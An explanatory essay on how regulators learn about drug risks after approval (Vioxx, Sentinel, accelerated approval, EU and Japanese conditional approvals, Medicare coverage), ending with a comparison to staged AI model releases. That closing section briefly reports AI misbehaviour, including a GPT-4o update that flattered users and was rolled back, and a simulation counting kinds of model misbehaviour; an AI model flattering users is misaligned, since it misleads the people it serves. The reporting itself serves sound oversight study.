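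In September 2004, a trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon settled the question of its clotting risk. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among 2,586 patients, 46 taking Vioxx had events caused by blood clots, compared with 26 taking a placebo. Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug worldwide that month. FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) states that the agency had not required the withdrawal.

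Estimates of the damage are large and uncertain. David Graham, a scientist in FDA's Office of Drug Safety, testified about the drug to a Senate committee (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), he called the episode "a profound regulatory failure" and suggested that 26,000 to 55,600 Americans might have died, figures that his superior at FDA disputed at the hearing.

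Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They applied the excess seen in the placebo trial, 16 per 1,000 patients, to more than 80 million users. The estimate is probably too high, because many users must have taken Vioxx only briefly, and in the researchers' own data the risk was clearly raised only after three months of continuous use.

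Several researchers have since asked whether medical records could have exposed the problem sooner. Patadia and colleagues replayed the history using the records of 30 million Europeans. By the third quarter of 2000, people taking Vioxx were having heart attacks at 4.5 times the rate of people not taking it. In the World Health Organization's database of voluntary reports, the signal didn't cross the usual threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after or around the time the drug left the market. About 93 percent of the heart attacks eventually reported had happened before the withdrawal, but the reports came in only once the risk was public. (The search terms didn't include plain "myocardial infarction", so it may have missed some earlier reports.)

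The figure of 4.5 also needs caution because the analysis did not correct for other differences between people who took Vioxx and people who didn't, and arthritis itself is associated with heart disease. As more data came in, the estimate fell to about 2. The researchers add that, in practice, such records can take six months to a year to become available.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British family doctors' records to try two study designs that deal better with this problem. The first compared 3,218 Vioxx users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who hadn't. Current users had an 18 percent higher risk than past users, and the difference became clear after three years of sales. The second compared each patient's Vioxx use in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods. In this comparison, taking Vioxx was associated with an 83 percent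 higher risk, which became clear after two years.

The researchers conclude that two years would have been enough, but three is the safer answer. While a new drug's sales are growing, patients are more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, even if it does no harm. The self-comparison can make that growth look like a risk. Even with three years, the signal would have come in 2002, more than two years before the withdrawal.

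An earlier signal would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and FDA had held trial results pointing the same way since 2000. The records might have added a comparison with people taking no painkiller, which bears directly on whether naproxen was protecting anyone. But a placebo-controlled trial of 2,586 people could also answer that question, and investigators could have run one before the drug went on sale and millions of people took it. Vioxx is therefore a weaker example than its fame suggests of a harm that can be discovered only after release.

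### Searching the records

*Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* describes how the public outcry over Vioxx led Congress to pass the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The law required FDA to build a national system for finding drug risks in health records and gave it the power to order safety studies after approval. Before that, FDA had mostly relied on companies to agree to post-approval studies. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that about 90 percent of those between 1990 and 2004 were voluntary.

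Before FDA can order a company to run a safety study, the law requires it to determine that voluntary reports and the new record system aren't enough to answer the question (Sentinel Initiative, *Sentinel ICPE 2017 Symposium Snapshot of the First Year Integrating Sentinel*, 2017). If the record system is enough, FDA does the study itself.

That system is Sentinel, and its main tool is ARIA (Active Risk Identification and Analysis). Insurers and other data holders convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. FDA sends out a program, each data holder runs it and returns only summary results, and a central office combines them. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) reports that 128.7 million people were enrolled and adding new data in April 2024. Unlike the voluntary reports, these records show how many people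 took a drug, so FDA can calculate rates of harm.

Sentinel is often most useful for following up a suspicion that began elsewhere. In one case, FDA staff read a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had dropped dangerously after treatment with nadolol, a heart drug in the class called beta-blockers. They used Sentinel to find out how many children were taking beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low. FDA combined the results with voluntary reports, other case reports and data from poison centres, and added a warning to the whole class.

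FDA can also use Sentinel to clear a drug of a suspected harm. Animal studies and an early registry report had suggested that modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, and its close relative armodafinil might cause birth defects. FDA searched the records for heart defects and then for other malformations, and found no link with either drug.

Regulators also learn when findings lead them to loosen a rule. From 2015, FDA required doctors prescribing the schizophrenia drug clozapine to document regular blood tests, because the drug can wipe out infection-fighting white cells. FDA used Sentinel to see how many patients were getting the tests and how often their white cells fell. It presented the results to its advisers in 2024 and ended the requirement in June 2025.

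From 2022 to 2024, FDA advanced 86 Sentinel studies. They contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal, and 17 of them helped FDA conclude that no action was needed. By comparison, 319 label changes followed the published signals from voluntary reports between 2008 and 2019, about 27 for each year of signals. The two counts could overlap, since a Sentinel study may follow up a signal from the reports, but despite their faults, voluntary reports still seem to start most of the changes.

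The search for harms that nobody suspects has produced even less. FDA now runs a program called TreeScan, which checks diagnoses from broad categories to specific conditions without starting from a suspected harm. For the diabetes drug semaglutide, it raised alerts for nausea and diarrhoea, which doctors already knew about, and for obesity and sleep apnoea, which many patients probably had before they took the drug. Across all the drugs searched, FDA opened formal inquiries into two alerts and closed both at the first stage. These were widely used drugs whose main side effects trials had already found, so the result is partly reassuring, but it doesn't yet show that the method can detect a harm like the one Vioxx caused.

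ARIA's main limitation is missing detail. The Sentinel Operations Center lists the reasons FDA found ARIA inadequate for particular safety concerns in those three years. Leaving aside unexpected harms in pregnancy, the records lacked clinical data such as laboratory results for 60 concerns. An insurance claim, for example, shows that a doctor ordered a liver test but may not show the result. For 25 concerns, the records didn't follow patients long enough, often because the concern was cancer. Too few patients was a reason for only 3.

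Harm to a pregnancy or fetus appears far more often than any other concern on the Sentinel Initiative's public list of concerns raised about new drugs. Companies rarely test new drugs in pregnant women, so knowledge of these harms has to come from use, but FDA usually can't rely on ARIA to assess them.

### Did the 2007 law speed things up?

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (first published in December 2025), compares drugs approved before and after the law took effect in March 2008. It covers all 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and counts only the more serious FDA responses: withdrawals for safety, new or stronger boxed warnings, and public safety communications. By the end of 2024, FDA had taken at least one of these actions for 130 of the drugs (23 percent).

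Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7 percent of the older drugs and 14.4 percent of the newer ones. After adjusting for the kinds of drugs involved, the researchers found no statistically significant change in the time to the first action. They estimated that this time had fallen to 40 percent of its earlier length, but the plausible range was 15 to 107 percent, so the data are consistent with either a large improvement or none.

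One clear difference was that, among drugs that faced an action within five years, the median time to it fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. That 16-month drop overstates how much sooner FDA acted, because a smaller share of the newer drugs faced any action, which also affects the median. Counting per 100 drugs approved avoids this problem. Before the law, about 10 in every 100 had faced an action by 3.1 years. After it, about 11 in every 100 had by 2.5 years, so FDA reached the same point roughly seven months sooner. The rest of the drop in the median comes from fewer actions late in the five-year period, which could mean that the newer drugs were safer or that FDA had yet to find their harms.

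Among 260 of the newer drugs, approved from late 2013 on, the first safety action took about a third as long to come when FDA had used its new power to require a study at approval (time ratio 0.35, range 0.15 to 0.80). By that estimate, an action that would otherwise take ten years would take three and a half.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, 36 of them (69 percent) had faced at least one safety action, typically about two years after approval. Of the 13 drugs whose required confirmatory study was to include safety analyses, 12 (92 percent) later had an action, compared with 24 of the other 39 (62 percent).

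Most of the gap between this 69 percent and the 23 percent in the larger study comes from what the researchers counted. Mooghali and colleagues included ordinary new warnings, which 33 of the 52 drugs received. Only 6 drugs got a new boxed warning, 4 were the subject of a safety communication and 2 left the market for safety reasons. Those three groups include at most 12 of the 52 drugs, which is also 23 percent.

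### Cause or marker

Requiring a safety study may make FDA find harms sooner, or FDA may require studies for the drugs it already suspects, which would have run into trouble even without the study.

The law makes the second explanation more likely. According to the FDA's staff manual, the agency can order a safety study only to assess a known serious risk or a signal of one, or to look for an unexpected risk when existing data suggest there may be one.

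Suppose the FDA orders studies for 100 suspect drugs, 40 of which are harmful, and orders none for 100 others, 10 of which are harmful. Even if the studies find none of the harms and doctors' reports reveal all 50, safety actions will be four times as common among the drugs with studies.

Other results from Doernberg and colleagues show that their method picks up markers of this kind. Drugs with breakthrough designation faced action much sooner (a time ratio of 0.10), a stronger association than the one for required studies. The designation is probably a marker of drugs that reach the market with less testing, or that many patients start taking quickly, since it can't itself detect a side effect. Drugs whose review took more than 400 days also faced action much sooner (0.16), perhaps because the reviewers had found something to worry about.

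The cancer study offers a little evidence that suspicion doesn't explain the whole gap. Its main comparison concerns confirmatory trials, which FDA requires for accelerated approvals whether or not it suspects a safety problem, though suspicion may still affect whether the approval letter asks for safety analyses. Mooghali and colleagues also looked at separate safety studies, which FDA can legally require only when it has grounds for suspicion. If suspicion explained the whole gap, the gap should be larger for these studies, but it was slightly smaller. Of the drugs with such a requirement, 76 percent later had a safety action, compared with 50 percent of those without.

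The researchers treat the first gap as real and the second as no difference, because only the first was statistically significant. But the gaps are 31 and 26 percentage points, and with so few drugs there is little reason to treat them differently. If just one of the 12 drugs had avoided a safety action, the first gap wouldn't have been significant either.

Another part of the same study gives better evidence that looking harder finds more harms. Of the drugs that FDA later converted to regular approval, 79 percent had received new warnings, compared with 27 percent of those that lost their original indication. The converted drugs had passed their confirmatory trials, so they were probably not more dangerous. They more likely stayed in use longer, in more patients and more trials, which gave doctors and investigators more chances to notice harm. The number of warnings a drug has may therefore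 partly reflect how closely people have studied it.

Required studies probably do some of both, but these figures can't show the proportions. We would learn much more by tracing each safety action back to the evidence that prompted it. If the harm was usually the one that the required study was designed to measure, and the study's results came before the warning, the requirement was working as intended. If the first evidence was usually a doctor's report of a harm that no study was designed to detect, as with the infant on nadolol, the requirement mainly marked the drugs that FDA was already watching.

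## Rules that make continued sale depend on new evidence

An accelerated approval in the United States lasts until somebody ends it. If the company with the imagined lung cancer pill falls behind on its survival trial, the pill stays on sale unless FDA officials decide to act and are ready to defend the decision. By contrast, a conditional authorisation in the European Union (EU) expires after a year unless regulators renew it, and in Japan the conditional approval of a cell or gene therapy ends on a fixed date. Public insurers can also refuse to pay for a drug outside a study, even when companies may legally sell it.

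| Lever | What triggers it | Who has to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review of cancer approvals, from late 2020 | A failed or missing trial | FDA asks, the company gives way | 20 voluntary withdrawals in two years |
| US law of 2022 | No trial under way at approval, or broken conditions later | The company before approval, FDA afterwards | At least one refusal and one contested withdrawal |
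| EU conditional authorisation | The end of each year | Regulators, who must renew or refuse | Mostly renewals, with a few recent refusals |
| Japan's time-limited approval | The end of a fixed term | The company, which must apply again | Two products left the market in 2024 |
| Medicare's coverage with evidence development | A decision to pay only within studies | Whoever runs the study | Some clear answers, but none for Aduhelm |
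| England's Cancer Drugs Fund | The end of an agreed period of data collection | The company, which must bring data and a price | Routine funding for most drugs reassessed |

A time limit changes little if officials nearly always extend it. Suppose the FDA has a 20 percent chance each year of ending an unconfirmed approval, and European regulators have an 80 percent chance each year of renewing a similar authorisation. Both drugs then stay on sale for an average of five years (1 ÷ 0.2). An expiry date helps only if it makes officials more willing to end approvals or companies quicker to produce evidence.

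### A clean-up without new powers

FDA's cancer centre launched Project Confirm in 2021. Its main product is a set of public lists that separate cancer accelerated approvals into those with verified benefit, those still under study and those withdrawn without confirmed benefit. At the time, the centre was also reviewing approvals whose trials had failed or never finished. Four immunotherapy indications had already been withdrawn and six had been sent to FDA's outside advisers in 2021. Citeline's *Oncology Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* projected that five more might come up for review over the following two years.

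All this happened under rules that had existed since 1992. Of the 24 cancer withdrawals that FDA dates between late December 2020 and November 2024, 15 came before the end of 2022, when Congress strengthened the agency's powers. Only one of the nine later withdrawals, Pepaxto's, went through the new withdrawal procedure. The largest wave of withdrawals in the program's history therefore had little to do with new legal authority. Officials asked companies to give up indications, and the companies mostly agreed.

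The wave had other causes besides the review. FDA had approved many immunotherapies between 2016 and 2019, and results from their trials were arriving at about this time. Congress was also considering reform, which may have made some companies more cooperative in 2022.

The review is a good example of a regulator changing its practice in response to its own record, at least in one medical field. Project Confirm also made the practice easier to sustain, because anyone can now look up a cancer approval that has gone years without confirmation. Kaltenboeck and colleagues suggest that it may be one reason people regard cancer surrogates as better established than those in other fields, though that reputation is not itself evidence that the surrogates predict survival.

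### Aduhelm and the law of 2022

Aduhelm (aducanumab) is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials early because they seemed bound to fail, then reanalysed the data and argued that the drug had worked at a high dose in one of them. FDA's advisers voted against regular approval. In June 2021 the agency gave the drug accelerated approval instead, using plaque removal as the surrogate.

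This was an odd use of a surrogate, because accelerated approval normally lets FDA act before anyone has measured whether patients benefit. Here, researchers had already measured patients' memory and daily functioning in two large trials. FDA's advisers had found the results inadequate, and three of them resigned over the approval. Congressional investigators later raised the possibility that FDA had used accelerated approval to get around evidence too weak for full approval.

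The agency's files were also incomplete. They recorded 13 meetings with Biogen about the drug, while the congressional investigators found at least 40, according to *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals* in Becker's Hospital Review.

At the end of 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The law lets FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and withdraw approval through a faster procedure. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also set up a council within FDA to keep its divisions consistent.

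The new rules mainly deal with late trials and slow withdrawals, which commenters had predicted in 1992. They hardly address what had gone wrong with Aduhelm, which was a disputed judgement on the day of approval. The Aduhelm dispute gave Congress a reason to fix faults that were already well documented. The Inspector General counted overdue trials in response to Aduhelm and published the count three months before the law passed. Citeline's *OIG Accelerated Approval Report Spotlights Financial Costs Ahead Of Congressional Debate* observed that the Inspector General's report broke no new ground.

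It probably took thirty years because few people are in a position to complain about a late trial. Patients who take an ineffective drug can't tell that they would have done as well without it, but patients who fear that a drug will be withdrawn know what they could lose, and so does the company. Each unconfirmed drug also cost any one taxpayer little. Aduhelm could have cost far more, because Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year for a disease that affects millions of older Americans. At that price, treating one million people would cost $56 billion a year. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its 2022 premiums partly to prepare for the cost, so people who would never take the drug had a reason to care about the evidence behind it.

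This explanation fits the order of events, but a single case can't test it. The program had also grown quickly in the years before, so Congress might have acted eventually without Aduhelm.

### What "underway" came to mean

FDA applied the new rule before defining it. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* reports that in March 2024 the agency rejected Regeneron's antibody odronextamab because of the enrolment status of its confirmatory trials. A Regeneron executive complained that the industry needed to know what "well underway" meant. FDA issued its draft guidance ten months after the rejection.

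FDA asks companies in the guidance to propose benchmarks before they apply, such as the number of patients enrolled, the number of participating hospitals, or the share of the deaths or relapses needed for the final analysis. For the imagined pill, the company might promise to enroll 200 of its 600 patients and open the trial at 40 hospitals by the expected approval date. If it enrolls only 90 patients by then, FDA will consider its reasons and its plan to catch up before deciding whether approval is still appropriate.

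These benchmarks are the most useful part of the guidance, because without them a company could enroll one patient and say that its trial had begun. They also let officials compare progress with a number the company chose. But missing a benchmark does not automatically block approval, and FDA says only that it "generally intends" to require a trial to be under way. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, so its definition binds neither FDA nor companies, although the power to refuse approval comes from the statute.

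The guidance also allows exceptions for some rare diseases. Forzinity (elamipretide), a drug for Barth syndrome, shows why FDA might want them. Barth syndrome damages the heart and muscles, mostly in boys, and fewer than 150 people in the United States have it. A randomised trial found no benefit, and the maker, Stealth BioTherapeutics, then relied on results from patients who kept taking the drug after the randomised part ended.

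FDA refused full approval but suggested knee strength as a surrogate, and in September 2025 it granted accelerated approval on that basis, before the confirmatory trial had started. The small company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher for faster review of another drug, which FDA awards with some rare-disease approvals, so it needed the approval to afford the trial. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that enrolment had to begin in early 2026. Allowing approval before the trial began is defensible, since a strict rule might have meant neither a drug nor a trial. But this exception also makes the rule weakest for the diseases in which trials are hardest to finish.

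Companies and insurers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they welcomed the early-start rule. The main objection comes from *Enhance the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a set of policy recommendations from the Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute at the University of Southern California. It warns that the rule may delay approvals by moving work from after approval to before it, and asks FDA to track how long approvals take relative to the start of trials. This tracking would show how much longer patients wait because of the rule.

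### Whether FDA learned from its own record

In January 2025 the HHS Inspector General published a second report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, this time on how FDA had decided to approve drugs. The Inspector General's office examined 24 drugs and found problems with three: Aduhelm, Makena and Exondys 51. FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. For two of them, it had relied on analyses the company had not originally planned.

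The report made two recommendations. FDA agreed to keep better records of its meetings with companies and did so. It rejected the recommendation to define when the new council must advise on an application. The Inspector General closed that recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

The rejected recommendation was the one that might have changed a decision like Aduhelm's. The USC Schaeffer Center reasonably objects that a formal role for the council could complicate appeals within the agency. It also considers three drugs out of 24 a narrow problem. It proposes instead that FDA explain in writing every approval that goes against its advisers' vote. By the center's figures, FDA follows its advisers 97 percent of the time when they favour a drug and 67 percent of the time when they oppose it. A written explanation would let later officials check whether the reasons had held up, though it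 would not stop a bad approval.

The council has left little public evidence of what it does. FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* records three meetings that year. Members heard about recent approvals, guidance in preparation and the 180-day progress reports, and discussed the role of advisory committees in faster withdrawals. The report lists 12 new accelerated approvals by early December, eight of them in cancer. It doesn't show how many progress reports arrived, how many trials were behind, or whether any discussion altered a decision. The council may be doing useful work in private, but outside readers can't tell from this report.

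A more ambitious way to learn would be to check whether past surrogates predicted what happened to patients. FDA has better material for this than anyone, with more than 300 accelerated approvals to examine. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, announced such a review in October 2025, covering cancer and other diseases, according to BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025). He left the agency within days. If FDA completes the review and then stops accepting surrogates that predicted poorly, it will be using the failures of old drugs to set the standard for new ones, which faster withdrawals alone can't do.

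### The rules in 2026

The clearest recent case is Zepzelca (lurbinectedin), which the FDA approved in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown after chemotherapy. Tumours had shrunk in an early trial. The confirmatory trial, LAGOON, randomly assigned 724 people to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose with a second drug, or standard chemotherapy. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports median survival of 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone, 10.9 months with the combination and 10.7 months with standard chemotherapy. Neither Zepzelca treatment did better than chemotherapy.

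The manufacturer, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced the result on June 12, 2026, and said in August that it would ask FDA to remove the indication. FDA withdrew it on September 30, 110 days after the announcement and before a journal had published the full results. That is less than a fifth of the 1.6 years typical of the earlier sample of failed cancer trials. The withdrawal also removed an option that some patients might reasonably prefer, since serious treatment-related side effects affected 35 percent of people on Zepzelca alone and 64 percent of those on chemotherapy. But FDA had granted accelerated approval based on a predicted benefit, and the trial showed no sign of longer survival.

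The 110 days came at the end of more than six years on the market. An earlier trial, which combined a lower dose of Zepzelca with another drug, missed its survival goal within months of the approval, and LAGOON began only after that. Even an immediate withdrawal in June 2026 would have shortened the drug's time on the market by only about 5 percent, while starting LAGOON before approval could have shortened it much more.

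Zepzelca stayed on sale for another use in lung cancer. Xpovio lost its lymphoma indication in April but stayed on sale for myeloma. Neither case shows what happens when a company stands to lose its only product.

The two Sarepta drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that failed their confirmatory trial will be a harder test. According to NeurologyLive (2026), FDA has agreed to review the company's request for full approval, which also relies on records from ordinary care, and is due to decide by February 28, 2027. If FDA grants the request, companies will have reason to think that favourable records can make up for a failed trial.

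The reforms also don't cover most of the studies that FDA requires after approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that FDA approved in 2021 although agency experts had argued against it. FDA required a safety study of 300 patients, partly to look for liver damage. By late 2025 the company had enrolled 21. In the meantime, FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug from reports of its ordinary use, and in April 2026 it proposed to withdraw the approval.

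### Approvals that run out

The EU has granted conditional authorisations since 2006. To qualify, a medicine must address an unmet need and have benefits that outweigh its risks, and the company must be likely to supply full data later. Each authorisation lasts one year. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews the company's progress and advises the European Commission on whether to renew.

In the first ten years, no conditional authorisation ended because the evidence had turned out badly. The EU granted 30, of which 11 became standard authorisations, 17 were still conditional at the end of the period and two ended for commercial reasons. This could be because the EMA chose its medicines well or because yearly renewal had become routine, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

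The history of Translarna (ataluren), another Duchenne drug, supports the second reading. The EU authorised it in 2014, and later trials failed to confirm that it worked. The EMA first advised against renewal in 2023, but the Commission asked it to reconsider, and the authorisation did not end until March 2025. By then, the yearly renewal deadline had passed about ten times. Patients' families wanted the drug, as families in the United States wanted Elevidys, and European officials found it no easier to refuse them than the FDA did.

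European conditions also differ somewhat from FDA's. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* (Nakamura, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 gene therapies approved early by FDA, the EU or both. Six of FDA's eight approvals relied on surrogates or tumour shrinkage, while seven of the EU's eleven relied on outcomes that patients would notice, such as bleeding in haemophilia. Accordingly, FDA mostly required later proof of a predicted benefit, whereas the EMA more often required the final results of a trial, longer follow-up or a patient registry.

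Part of this difference comes from the diseases, since five of the eight American products treated cancer but only four of the eleven European ones did. The difference still matters when comparing the two records, because a European company may satisfy its conditions by showing that an observed benefit lasts, which is usually easier than showing that a surrogate predicted a benefit. A higher conversion rate in the EU would therefore not prove that European regulators enforce their conditions better.

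Japan puts the greatest burden on the company. Since 2014 it has allowed cell and gene therapies to be sold for up to seven years based on early signs that they work. Before the term ends, the company must apply again with better evidence, or the approval expires.

HeartSheet, a patch grown from a patient's own muscle cells and placed on a failing heart, received such an approval in 2015 for five years, after a trial in seven patients. The government later extended the term by three years. In 2024 an expert panel concluded that the new data did not show that the patches worked, and the product left the market. Collategen, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, received a five-year approval in 2019. Its maker, AnGes, withdrew its application for full approval in 2024 after the later data did not repeat the earlier results.

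In both cases the deadline led to a decision. Officials did not have to propose a withdrawal or hold a hearing, and the companies could not keep selling just by waiting. But HeartSheet was on sale for almost nine years, longer than most of the US cancer indications withdrawn since 2020. Japan's rules also did not guarantee good evidence. The required studies compared treated patients with others but did not assign treatment at random, so a favourable result might have been hard to trust.

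Japan kept the scheme. In July 2024, the same month the panel rejected HeartSheet, the government conditionally approved Akuugo, a cell therapy for paralysis after brain injury. The two failures show that an approval can end without a long legal fight if the law makes ending it the default. They don't show that the scheme is bad, since early approval is supposed to include some products that fail.

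### Paying only for evidence

Medicare has a similar rule, called coverage with evidence development, under which it pays for a treatment only if patients take part in a study. The best early example was surgery to remove damaged lung tissue in severe emphysema. Medicare stopped paying for the operation outside a randomised trial, which 1,218 patients joined. The trial found no overall gain in survival, but it identified one group of patients who benefited and another with a high risk of dying soon after the operation. Medicare then paid for the operation in the first group but not the second. This is among the most complete examples of institutional learning in medicine, and it worked because Medicare controlled access and the study had a randomised comparison group.

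Later uses have been less decisive. Several study requirements, including those for cochlear implants and artificial hearts, lasted more than a decade. From 2013 to 2023, Medicare required studies for brain scans that detect amyloid. It dropped the requirement when doctors needed the scans to select patients for new Alzheimer's drugs. The end of a requirement therefore doesn't always mean that the study answered its question.

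In 2022 Medicare announced that it would pay for Aduhelm, which FDA had already approved, and other amyloid-clearing antibodies with accelerated approval only in randomised trials. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that Medicare usually covered FDA-approved drugs without such conditions, and that it was now demanding clinical data FDA had not required before approval. Few patients took Aduhelm, and BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* calls its launch disappointing. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and stopped the confirmatory trial.

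Medicare avoided paying billions of dollars for Aduhelm, a drug whose benefit was doubtful, but nobody will learn from that trial whether it worked. A payer can force a company to choose between producing evidence and leaving the market, and a company that expects a bad result or can't make money will leave.

Leqembi (lecanemab), a similar antibody, entered its confirmatory trial in 2019, three years before Medicare's decision, so the payment rule can't have caused the trial. The trial found a modest slowing of decline, FDA converted the drug's approval in July 2023, and Medicare widened coverage but still required doctors to enter patients in a registry. A registry can show how often the drug causes brain swelling or bleeding, but it is much less suited to measuring whether the drug slows a disease that progresses at different speeds in different people.

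A milder option is to pay less for a drug until the evidence arrives. Medicare proposed this in 2023 for drugs with accelerated approval and dropped the plan in 2025. Such a discount mainly motivates companies that expect their trials to succeed. Suppose the imagined pill earns $200 million a year and the payer withholds 20 percent until the trial succeeds. A company that expects success gains $40 million for each year sooner it finishes the trial, but one that expects failure still earns $160 million for each year it delays. The discount therefore does little to speed up the trials that matter most for removing bad drugs. A discount that grew each year after the deadline would work better.

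The USC Schaeffer Center objects that such payment rules could restrict patients' access to drugs FDA has approved and make Medicare repeat FDA's scientific reviews. It adds that federal price limits can begin nine or 13 years after a drug's first approval, even an accelerated one. A company would then face lower payment both before its drug's benefit is confirmed and after the price limits begin, and might avoid accelerated approval altogether. The objection about repeated work is less convincing for Aduhelm, because FDA had judged that plaque removal was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, while Medicare had to decide whether the treatment was reasonable and necessary for its patients.

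England has tried both a loose and a strict version of conditional payment. The first Cancer Drugs Fund, which began in 2011, paid for cancer drugs that the National Health Service (NHS) did not routinely fund. It collected too little usable data on patients' outcomes to show what benefit the spending had produced. Since 2016 the Fund has paid only for drugs that look promising but uncertain. The company and the NHS agree in advance on the question to answer, the data to collect and how long the arrangement will last. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost, then reassesses the drug.

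Most drugs that have gone through this second assessment have won routine funding. The first Fund lacked this high rate of decisions. But the rate is a less reliable guide to how often the new data settled how much a drug helps, because NICE considers price along with benefit. Suppose the imagined pill costs £60,000 per patient, and the new data leave it unclear whether it adds three months of life or six. If the company cuts the price to £25,000, the pill may be worth buying even at three months, so NICE can recommend it while doctors still don't know how much longer their patients will live.

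### The same drugs under different rules

Comparing whole programs can mislead, because they differ in their products and age as well as their rules. By August 2025, for example, China had granted 105 conditional approvals to cancer drugs based on trials without a comparison group. Two (2 percent) had been withdrawn, compared with 23 of 161 (14 percent) in the United States. Of the Chinese approvals, 78 were still waiting for an outcome, mostly because they were recent, so the low withdrawal rate is weak evidence that China is reluctant to remove drugs. Among approvals with an outcome, 2 of 27 had been withdrawn in China (7 percent) and 23 of 94 in the United States (24 percent).

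*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* also reports on 38 approvals that both countries granted for the same uses, which removes most of the difference in products. China had converted 11, withdrawn one and left 26 open. The United States had converted 12, withdrawn four and left 22 open. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. China also approved these drugs later, so its regulators had less time to act. Most of the apparent difference between the countries disappears in this fairer comparison, although the data don't rule out that China is slower to withdraw failed drugs.

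Individual drugs allow a similar check on Europe's yearly renewals. Blenrep, a myeloma drug, failed its confirmatory trial in 2022. It lost its US approval in February 2023, after FDA had asked the company to withdraw it, and its EU authorisation about a year later, when the Commission declined to renew it. The liver drug Ocaliva also failed its trial, but the EU acted first, revoking the authorisation in 2024, while US sales continued into 2025. But EU regulators revoked it through a separate decision rather than letting it lapse at a renewal date, and the company challenged them in court, much as a US manufacturer might have done.

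These two drugs are too few to rank the systems, but they are evidence against the idea that an expiry date reliably gets failed drugs off the market sooner. FDA was faster when the company cooperated, and the EU was faster when its officials were willing to use a power that FDA also has. Japan's fixed terms look stronger because the company has to win a new approval, but the evidence is only two products in a small program, and one of them received a three-year extension.

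## What AI developers have found out by releasing models in stages

AI developers have corrected some faults within days of noticing them, whereas the fastest withdrawal in the sample of failed cancer drugs took three months. They have also learned a lot from research partners, their own staff and selected customers before releasing a model to the public. But they rarely set a question to answer and a deadline for answering it in advance, and the faults they corrected quickly were visible in the model's output.

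| Case | Question set beforehand | Who looked | Decision | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Whether people would misuse it, with no threshold | OpenAI and four research partners | Full release, as planned | A template for sharing models, talks on publication norms |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None about flattery | OpenAI and users | Rollback within days | New tests and launch rules, announced by OpenAI |
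| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | None about the failures that appeared | OpenAI | Access paused, later restored | New tests, training and monitoring |
| Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026 | None with a pass mark | Anthropic, its partners and outside testers | General release with safeguards | Very broad safeguards, later narrowed |
| Deployment simulation, 2026 | How often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur | OpenAI | No specific release decision named | A new check before release |

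### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 and described its release as a "publication experiment". It released the smallest of four versions immediately, two larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, and wanted time between versions to study the risks.

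In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could change its plan to release the largest version. But OpenAI didn't say how much misuse would be too much, so no particular result would have obliged it to withhold that version.

The partners' findings gave OpenAI reasons both for release and for caution. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. According to OpenAI, the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to release the largest version. The next largest version, released in August, had brought a bigger gain (0.65 points against 0.19). A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training on extremist writing could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies.

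OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest version's text with about 95 percent accuracy, and judged this too weak to rely on alone. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 posts on a forum are machine-written, and the detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the machine-written posts but also 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so people wrote about five in six of the flagged posts.

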